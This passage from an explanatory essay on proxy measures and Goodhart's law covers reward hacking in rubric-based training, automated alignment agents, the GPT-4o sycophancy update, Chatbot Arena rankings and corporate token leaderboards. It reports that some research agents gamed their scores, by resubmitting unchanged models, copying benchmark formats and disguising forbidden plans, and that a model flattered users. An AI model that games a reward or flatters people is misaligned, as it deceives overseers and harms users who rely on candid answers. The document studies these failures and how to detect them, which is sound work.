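Developers usually try to limit such damage by penalising the KL divergence, which keeps the trained system close to the original. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose an answer with a score of a million has a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds about 10 to the average score, while the KL divergence stays below 0.0001. The system scores much higher but is no more useful than before. But if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty lets the true value rise without limit, provided it has no upper bound.

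Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores, although one result on random text was ambiguous. Heavy tails are therefore not the obvious explanation for the decline that OpenAI measured. The researchers suspect instead that error depends on quality. A reward model might be accurate for excellent and terrible answers but erratic for mediocre ones. The highest scores would then go to mediocre answers, even if the model's errors averaged zero at every level of quality. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* raised a similar objection to its assumption that error is independent of quality, arguing that a proxy usually fails because it is used in situations unlike those for which people chose it.

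### Reward hacking with rubrics

When an AI system in training learns to raise its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring, researchers call it reward hacking. Much of the recent work concerns rubrics, lists of criteria that an LLM judge checks one by one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks the judge's score into three parts:

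score = true reward + bias + random noise.

Reward models' biases include favouring long answers and answers that contain claims about their own quality. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the average bias. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which models learned to fool the judge by adding wordy evaluations of their own work. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that other researchers have seen systems meet a rubric's literal requirements while the overall quality of their answers declined.

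*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect this during training. Every 20 steps, two judges grade the system's answers to requests unlike those in training. One is the judge that supplies the reward, and the other is a stronger model from a different family. A widening gap between their scores is the sign of hacking, because the gap would stay the same if the training judge were always five points too generous. If both judges overrate the same trick, the system can learn it without widening the gap, so it helps to use a judge from another family, and using a person would help more.

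### Automated researchers that improve a score

AI agents can also optimise a score by doing research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a model with it, received a score and tried again.

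The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original result and a perfect one the method had closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not score well if they neglected a benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

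The agents also did not know about one further benchmark for each fault. On all ten of these held-out tests, the method with the highest score beat the untrained model. Chen and colleagues then used the same tests to choose which of the leading methods to examine further. Scores used to select a method tend to overstate how good it is, so they ran their final check with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and length of conversation. Petri results also improved as the agents' scores rose, so there was no sign that the agents had optimised past the point where higher scores bring worse results. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, however, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

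Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The comparison exaggerates the agents' advantage because the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about two points, the top scorer would look about five points better than it was.

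Some agents tried to exploit this luck. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one flagged method, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its fault. These counts exclude any cheating the monitor missed.

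In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 per cent on Petri, close to the released model's 72 per cent. But this time the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check. Such audits can also miss serious problems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents showed.

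All ten faults already had benchmarks, so the agents' work was comparatively easy to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much other safety research is hard to supervise, and that automating it could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

### Stopping early, combining models and asking people again

A developer who knew the curve would stop at its peak, which is at 147 answers in the invented best-of-*n* example. Stopping early loses fairly little in that example, since stopping at ten answers lowers the gold score by 0.13 from its peak, while continuing to 60,000 lowers it by 0.27. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Neither method locates the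 peak, because the proxy score keeps rising past it.

Another remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. If error and true value have equal variances, half of the gain in a single model's score is real. Averaging four models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises the real share to 80 per cent. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the real share is only 62 per cent, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67. This fits studies cited by Aouad and colleagues in which ensembles reduced the damage, including one with the words "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" in its title.

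Fresh human labels address the problem more directly, because people can judge the unusual answers the system has begun to produce. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing reinforcement learning into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score rises by β*d* log *k*. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise it from 1.09 to 2.59. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because short rounds stay near the starting point, where the formula is least reliable, and the researchers did not test it. Dividing the training into rounds also does not reduce the regressional part of the problem.

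Developers can protect against rare, huge errors by capping the reward, but a cap can create a new fault. Kwa and colleagues point out that an automated trader with capped rewards has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming an enormous one.

### What companies can use

The calculation about luck also applies to people. If half the variance in salespeople's annual results is luck, the best of 100 can expect to keep half of her lead over the average next year. Averaging four years of results would raise the share due to skill to 80 per cent, if her luck is independent from year to year and her skill stays the same. In Deming's red bead exercise, that share was zero because the volunteers' results differed only by chance.

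The fitted curves do not transfer in the same way, because a company has no counterpart to the KL divergence and no reason to expect the same coefficients. Employees can also find out how a measure works and plan around it, whereas Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. On the other hand, employees cannot try 60,000 versions of a working day, and many people care about doing the job well even when the measure doesn't capture it. A company could therefore reach the peak earlier or later than these experiments suggest.

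The larger obstacle is that a company rarely has a gold measure, and it would not need a proxy if it had a cheap one. It may still be able to afford an occasional check. A helpline that rewards staff for short calls could phone 200 randomly chosen callers every quarter and ask whether their problem was solved. If the share who say yes falls from 70 to 55 per cent while calls get shorter, the target has probably begun to do harm. The margin of error on the difference between two quarters is about nine points, so the check would miss a small decline. Like the second test in American schools, the check should carry no rewards or penalties.

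## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval as a measure of quality

Few companies can afford to collect expert judgements continually, but ChatGPT's users rate its answers for free by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI gave those clicks a new role in training GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model told users what they wanted to hear, a fault called sycophancy. It praised foolish plans and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI's tests had not revealed the problem, and users in a trial had preferred the new version. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

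### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers test many small changes separately and then combine them in one update. In reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the weight of each signal influences what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

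An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.7, while two new signals each give the candid answer 0.2 and the flattering one 0.8. If developers add one new signal with a weight of 20 per cent, the candid answer still wins by 0.84 to 0.72. If they add both, each with a weight of 20 per cent, the main signal's weight falls to 60 per cent and the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.68, a problem that testing each change separately would not have revealed.

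Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, along with safety tests that focused mostly on malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users. An A/B test assigns versions at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be sampling error probably comes from the versions. But the test measures only what the company chooses to count, and only while it runs. OpenAI counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

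*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company had made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily.

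Experienced staff also talk to each new model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated language, and set up an internal chat channel to discuss the problem. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

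### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back HH, an update with good scores. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Complaints followed at once. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

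### What went wrong

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before launch measured it. High scores for coding and general usefulness were therefore no evidence that the model would tell a user his plan was bad. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The tests also treated immediate approval as a sign of lasting benefit. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A woman who hears that her business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up and lose her savings a year later, but her rating will stay positive. More ratings would not correct this error, because users share a preference for flattery and it does not average out. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes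 ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, that put personal dilemmas to 11 AI models. The models sided with the person asking 49 per cent more often than people did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they themselves were right.

The A/B test could not expose this mistake because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had rewarded. Return visits were not a much better check. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but the result is still a reason not to count frequent use as a benefit.

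Averages also hide rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. If all of them switched from approving to disapproving, the overall approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points.

The remaining mistake was the managers' decision to release the update because its numbers were good, despite the testers' warning. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision. The warning looks right in hindsight, but it was vague, and OpenAI does not say how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. If they object to half of all updates, always following their advice would block many good ones. Asking the testers to write down what was wrong, with examples, would have made their objection easier to check.

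### What OpenAI promised, and what changed

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat sycophancy and other behavioural problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy evaluations to its checks before release
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early
- collect and use feedback in a way that favours long-term satisfaction
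- give users more control over the chatbot's personality
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The system card for GPT-5, the safety report released with the model in August 2025, includes a sycophancy evaluation on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new default model 0.052, where lower is better. Early measurements showed that sycophancy fell by 69 per cent in real conversations with free users and by 75 per cent in those with paying users. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so the measure had become a target and needed outside confirmation.

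Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites research from the City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI's models therefore seem to have improved, although these studies focus on vulnerable users and provide less evidence about everyday flattery. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI was still adjusting the version of GPT-6 offered to users on its free and cheapest paid plans to make it less flattering.

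The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that some users reacted furiously when OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers, then retired it in February 2026. By then a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users. The claims do not establish that the chatbot caused the harm, and one man credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide.

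Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of many versions

User approval also decides public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that it beats model *j* with probability

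π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

This makes it possible to rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as both have been compared with some of the same models. The published scores use the same scale as GDPval-AA's Elo ratings, on which a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the version it entered in the Arena was not the one the public could download. The Arena's operators said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised its entry "to optimize for human preference". Surge AI, which supplies human-labelled data, gives an example of the result. When asked what time it was, the model responded with bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of answering.

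*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the month before the release. Companies could test several variants at once and publish only the score of the one they chose. This inflates published scores even if the variants are identical, because each score varies by chance. Suppose a company enters several copies of one model against evenly matched opponents. After *n* votes, each copy's share of wins has a standard error of √(0.25/*n*). Near 50 per cent, each percentage point of wins is worth about seven points on the Arena's scale, so the standard error of a score is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and six after 3,000.

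The best of *N* scores will exceed the true score by an average of the standard error times the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. That expected maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

| Identical copies tested | Average overstatement, 1,000 votes each | Average overstatement, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
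| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them work. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so nothing suggests that the copies differed. LMArena is right, but selective publication turns chance differences into an advantage.

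The operators have a better argument about the size of the effect. They estimate it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and add that it disappears as new votes arrive. If the site weights old and new votes equally, another 3,000 votes would halve the effect. The operators dismiss the 100-point gain claimed by Singh and colleagues because it comes from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread between variants. Singh and colleagues also report that simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another.

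A model with a 14-point advantage wins about 52 per cent of votes against an otherwise equal model, a difference no user would notice. The advantage can still lift it past several rivals in the weeks after a launch, when the ranking gets the most publicity. When variants really differ, choosing the one with the best score also tends to pick the one voters prefer, which LMArena considers a legitimate use of the site.

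LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It points to a testing policy published in March 2024 and says that any developer can submit as many variants as its system can handle. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. A company that tests exactly ten does not get the label, although by the same calculation the best of ten identical copies would score about 12 points too high after 2,000 votes. Willison criticised the site's first reply for ignoring the unpublished scores, which would help people judge how well a company is doing.

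Private tests also give developers more of the Arena's questions to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. The researchers also trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Its score on a general knowledge test slipped from 66.5 to 65.9. LMArena objects that an LLM, not visitors, judged the ArenaHard answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about Arena rankings, but it shows a gain on one test that did not carry over to another, as happened with school tests in Chicago.

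Even an honest ranking based on visitors' votes would only show what visitors like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such votes measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, rather than how well a model performs in long, consequential work. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. The company sells the kind of expert judgement it found missing from the votes, so its figure needs independent checking.

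### Formal evaluations or daily use?

Builders of AI products disagree about whether they need formal evaluations. Shreya Shankar, a computer scientist, and Hamel Husain, an engineer, teach a course on evaluation and estimate that it took 60 to 80 per cent of development time on their projects. Willison quotes their estimate and thinks a robust approach to evaluation is what most distinguishes well-engineered AI systems from hopeful guesswork.

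Shankar replied to the sceptics in a 2025 essay, *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone*. She defines evals broadly, as the systematic measurement of quality, and argues that successful teams that claim to do without them usually measure quality in other ways, such as by using the product every day and studying its failures. Coding assistants, the sceptics' favourite example, also benefit from the extensive testing that model developers have already done on code, but a team building a tool for an unusual task cannot rely on such testing.

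The case against formal evals is strongest when builders are demanding users of their own product. A programmer who works with her own coding assistant all day will notice faults that nobody thought to test for, and can fix them the same day. A test suite takes time to maintain and can make a team confident about the wrong things. Hacktrace's *Evals are a scam and we're being gaslit* rejects generic scores for relevance or toxicity as useless and accuses vendors of selling complexity. It argues that the only evals that matter lie in the relationship between builder and user. Some careful developers have doubts too. *Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026) finds Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam, who have launched more than 50 AI products for businesses, noticeably less enthusiastic about evals than Husain and Shankar.

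Both camps can cite the GPT-4o update. People who talked to the model noticed a fault that the offline evaluations had missed, as the sceptics would expect. But the users in the A/B test had also talked to it, and they liked it. Staying close to users therefore does not protect them when they enjoy something that harms them. Daily use by staff has a similar limit, because a designer at OpenAI is a poor substitute for somebody who is losing touch with reality. Likewise, most visitors to GOV.UK Chat cannot tell whether a tax answer is right.

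How formally a team needs to evaluate its product depends partly on how serious the product's mistakes are. LangWatch, which sells evaluation software, accepts in *Are evals dead?* that A/B tests and a few basic checks may do well for a product with plenty of traffic whose mistakes have minor consequences. ChatGPT met only the first of these conditions. Small changes are also hard to judge by intuition. In *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, Andrew Ng asks whether adding a fact-checking agent to a research system would improve its reports, which is hard to tell from reading a handful of them.

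Haldar's *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks* proposes adding some structure to the vibe check. A team collects a few dozen typical inputs and writes down the properties a good output should have, without specifying the exact answer. OpenAI's testers could have written 50 messages in which users seek praise for bad plans, and asked colleagues to count the endorsements without knowing which version had written each reply. If the March version endorsed 15 plans and HH endorsed 30, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19. Managers could then have weighed that difference against the A/B result, and the March version's 15 endorsements would also have given them reason to worry.

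## Token leaderboards: counting employees' use of AI

In 2025 several technology companies began to expect their employees to use AI and to count how much they used it. These counts did not measure the quality of the results, whereas ChatGPT's users had judged the answers they received. By early 2026 staff at Meta and Amazon could compare their usage on internal leaderboards, and some reportedly gave AI agents pointless work to climb the rankings. Meta's leaderboard closed in April 2026 and Amazon's in May. Meta later told engineers that it would not use such counts to measure their impact, while Amazon called the counts "deeply flawed" but kept them.

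### What a token count measures

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Munis (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate of about four characters per token in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*. Kumari (2026) explains in *Beyond tokenmaxxing* that AI providers charge many businesses for both input tokens, which the model receives, and output tokens, which it generates. An employer can therefore easily count each person's use, but finding out whether AI has improved that person's work takes time and judgement.

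AI agents can push the count far beyond anything a person could read. An agent works in steps, and at each step it usually sends the model the whole record of the work so far. Suppose the record starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with every step. Over *n* steps the model reads

20,000*n* + 1,000*n*(*n* − 1)

tokens. An agent that finishes a job in 50 steps uses 3.45 million input tokens, while one that takes 100 steps over the same job uses 11.9 million. An engineer whose agent loses its way would therefore score more than three times as high as a colleague who gave clear instructions.

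Managers did have a reason to start counting employees' use of AI. According to The Irish Times, many office workers hid their use of AI after the launch of ChatGPT because they feared it would look like cheating, and companies that had come to see its possibilities wanted to encourage them to use it.

### From expectation to competition

In April 2025 Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, made "reflexive AI usage" a "baseline expectation" and part of performance reviews. Teams that wanted more staff had to show why AI could not do the work. Microsoft made AI use compulsory for its developers and a core measure in their appraisals. Meta's head of personnel told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. In January 2026 the company changed its reviews to offer the highest performers much larger bonuses.

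A Meta employee then built Claudeonomics, a leaderboard named after Anthropic's Claude. It covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 token users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. Munis calculates that, at $5 per million tokens, the top user's 281 billion tokens could have cost more than $1.4 million. The actual cost was probably lower, because providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed and stored, and agents resend much of it. The leaderboard went offline in April 2026, two days after the news site The Information revealed it.

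Amazon had set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI tools every week. In 2026, usage figures began to appear on internal leaderboards, including one called KiroRank. In May the Financial Times reported that employees were automating unnecessary tasks to improve their ranking. The leaderboards came down that month, and a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

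Costs were rising too. Uber had used up its annual budget for AI coding tools by April, and in July the head of Instagram said that Meta was considering a token budget for each engineer. In August, Microsoft reportedly told its engineers not to treat token use as productivity. In September, Meta changed its review guidance to say that results "can be supported by AI or other means", according to Digital Trends. Amazon sent its software engineers a memo the same month and published it on 27 October.

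### What the companies confirmed

Both companies distanced themselves from the leaderboards. Meta told Munis that the employee who made Claudeonomics had taken it down without being asked. The Miami Herald reports that an Amazon spokesperson confirmed KiroRank had closed and called it an informal tracker created by a group of employees. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WTOP, described Meta as having "an internal competition rewarding token usage", which suggests more official involvement than Meta's account does. Munis also reports that Meta had a separate, official dashboard of software engineers' token use.

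The evidence of gaming comes mainly from unnamed employees. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) repeats the claim that started the Amazon story, which came from employees describing what their colleagues were doing. Neither company has published how many people inflated their totals or how much computing they wasted. Some employees presumably did inflate their totals, since Amazon's managers warned staff against it, but the practice may have been rare.

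Employees and companies also disagree about how the counts were used. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon had told staff the count would not affect their reviews, yet several said they believed managers were watching it. A Meta spokesperson said that the company had always judged people by their contributions and had not used labels such as "AI Native" in evaluations. Even if both statements are accurate, an employee who knows that her employer expects AI use and that her manager can see her total has a reason to raise it.

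### The case for counting

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of their own salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. If so, the tokens are a bargain, since the engineer costs twice as much and produces at least five times as much. But Bosworth was describing one engineer, who may have been exceptional before using the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that early adopters of AI at one software company had already been producing nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues. A company could therefore find that its heaviest users are its best engineers even if AI had no effect on anyone's output.

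The same doubt applies to Amazon's memo. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Terk Terkowitz, the engineer who wrote the memo, rejected token counts as targets but wrote that usage measures "correlate well with the outputs that matter". He asked managers to compare the lightest and heaviest users on their teams, to find out why the lightest users use AI so little and whether the heaviest users' output is rising with their use. This is a sensible way to learn from the count, provided that managers look at how each person's output has changed and don't just compare the two groups. Terkowitz also told engineers that work which does not benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing", which makes it safer to report a low number honestly.

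A better argument for counting is that people need a push to try new tools. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people will not change how they work without an incentive, though he also thought Amazon's competition was unhealthy. The study by He and colleagues gives this argument some support. Developers' output rose by only about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and doubled after roughly nine months, so someone who judged the tools after two weeks might have given up too early.

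### A count with an end date

The law firm Shoosmiths promised its staff a shared bonus of £1 million if together they sent a million prompts to Microsoft's Copilot in the year to March. The 1,200 employees reached the total four months early, averaging about 830 prompts each, or roughly five per working day. The chief executive said that in the first year the firm had been "less concerned" about what people did with the tool. The next bonus depends instead on staff gaining qualifications in a training scheme.

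This arrangement rewarded waste less than a leaderboard does. Nobody earned anything for prompts beyond the millionth, whereas an employee on a leaderboard can always be overtaken by a colleague who uses more AI. The bonus was for the whole firm, so an extra prompt brought its sender almost nothing. The count also ended after a year, before managers could get used to judging people by it. Amazon's weekly target also limited how much use counted, since a developer who had used AI on Monday could not help meet the target by using more on Tuesday.

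A firm can therefore probably use a usage count to encourage adoption for a while without turning it into a measure of performance. The count is still weak evidence of benefit. Shoosmiths' staff could have reached a million prompts with trivial questions, and the total does not show that the firm's clients got better or cheaper advice. In a similar case from before the AI boom, IBM set a target of 40 hours of training a year when employees averaged 31. It has since dropped the target, and the average is now 87. Employees evidently kept up the habit without the target, though other changes over ten years may have helped to form it.

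### From tokens to customers

A software company could count several things between the tokens it buys and the benefit to its customers. The table puts them in order.

| Measure | How it can rise without helping a customer |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Agents carry out pointless tasks |
| Lines of code | Programmers accept wordy or duplicated code |
| Pull requests (proposed changes) | Programmers split one change into several |
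| Releases | Teams publish trivial updates |
| Use by customers | People use the product out of compulsion or for lack of an alternative |

Measures lower in the table are closer to the goal, but they take longer to obtain and depend on more people. A token total covers one engineer and is available the same day, whereas a product's popularity may take a year to judge and depends partly on designers, salespeople and luck. This makes the upper measures tempting for anyone who has to assess individuals.

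He and colleagues studied the middle of this chain at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the output, over the same months, of colleagues whose AI use did not change.

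Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounts for only part of this rise. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level raised a developer's output by about 46 per cent. Using other methods, they estimated the average effect since adoption at 14 to 42 per cent, though one result at the low end was not statistically significant.

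Between July 2025 and April 2026, token spending on the main tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. Anyone who used token spending to measure output would have overestimated its growth about twelvefold. The tokens may still have been worth buying, since $856 for 44 pull requests is about $19 each, little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

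The company had made pull requests a target, so the researchers looked for signs of gaming. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas it would probably have shrunk if developers had been splitting their work. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose when each developer adopted AI and hardly at all when the company announced the target. Developers therefore probably did not meet the target by padding the count, but the researchers acknowledge that these checks do not show what the extra code was worth.

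Much of the burden fell on code review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person dropped from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers covered the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but neither that figure nor the target would show whether the code was slowly becoming harder to maintain. The company also had many new projects and no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. In projects begun before 2022, the gain was only about 12 per cent and not statistically significant.

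In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effects of AI tools through to software releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised lines of code by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by only 20 per cent.

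The study's most quoted comparison is slightly unfair to AI. It sets a 180 per cent rise in commits (saved batches of changes) against a 30 per cent rise in releases, but the commits figure includes the work of agents that run on their own. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for those agents, since the agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, the rise in commits is 140 per cent, still far more than the rise in releases.

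Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks. If people have to review and test the code, extra code is of little use until they do. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, suppose that code *C* and review *H* matter equally and both start at 1. With that elasticity, finished output is

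(½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If review stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 per cent, and no amount of extra code can raise it by more than 26 per cent.

Both studies find a substantial rise in pull requests. The company that He and colleagues studied eased its bottleneck by letting people read less of the code, and nobody has measured whether its customers benefited. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in those apps' total use during their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. This analysis does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits might be larger.

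### Surrogation and value capture

An Amazon employee who runs an agent on a pointless task knows that it is pointless. But if her manager concludes from her token total that she is doing well, he is making a mistake that accounting researchers call surrogation, in which managers come to treat a measure as though it were the goal it stands for.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) tested it in *Lost in Translation*, a laboratory experiment in which participants acted as managers. Those paid on a single measure of a strategic objective were more inclined to confuse the measure with the objective than those paid on several. In a 2013 study, the researchers found less surrogation among participants who had helped choose the strategy. The experiments are better evidence that surrogation occurs than of how common it is in companies, because people in a laboratory have little time to form habits or learn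 from mistakes. They also give no reason to think that combining tokens, prompts and active days would help, because all three measure use. The additional measures would have to reflect what employees achieved by using AI.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related change in people's own values, which he calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts to make decisions by that number instead. A person who buys a step counter for her health may end up pursuing steps when swimming would do her more good. Similarly, an engineer who took up programming to make useful things might come to judge her day by her token total. DT Next applies Nguyen's book *The Score* to token counts and emphasises his point that standard measures make people easy to compare by leaving out what is distinctive about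 their work.

Removing a leaderboard immediately takes away the reason for gaming it, but a manager who has learned to see heavy use as good work may go on promoting heavy users. Nguyen's argument rests on philosophical analysis and examples, and there is no good evidence yet that engineers have come to see high token counts as good work. Those who complained to reporters clearly had not. One told the Financial Times, in an article that The Irish Times republished, that his company was pushing staff to "adapt our problems to the tool rather than the other way around".

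### Wells Fargo

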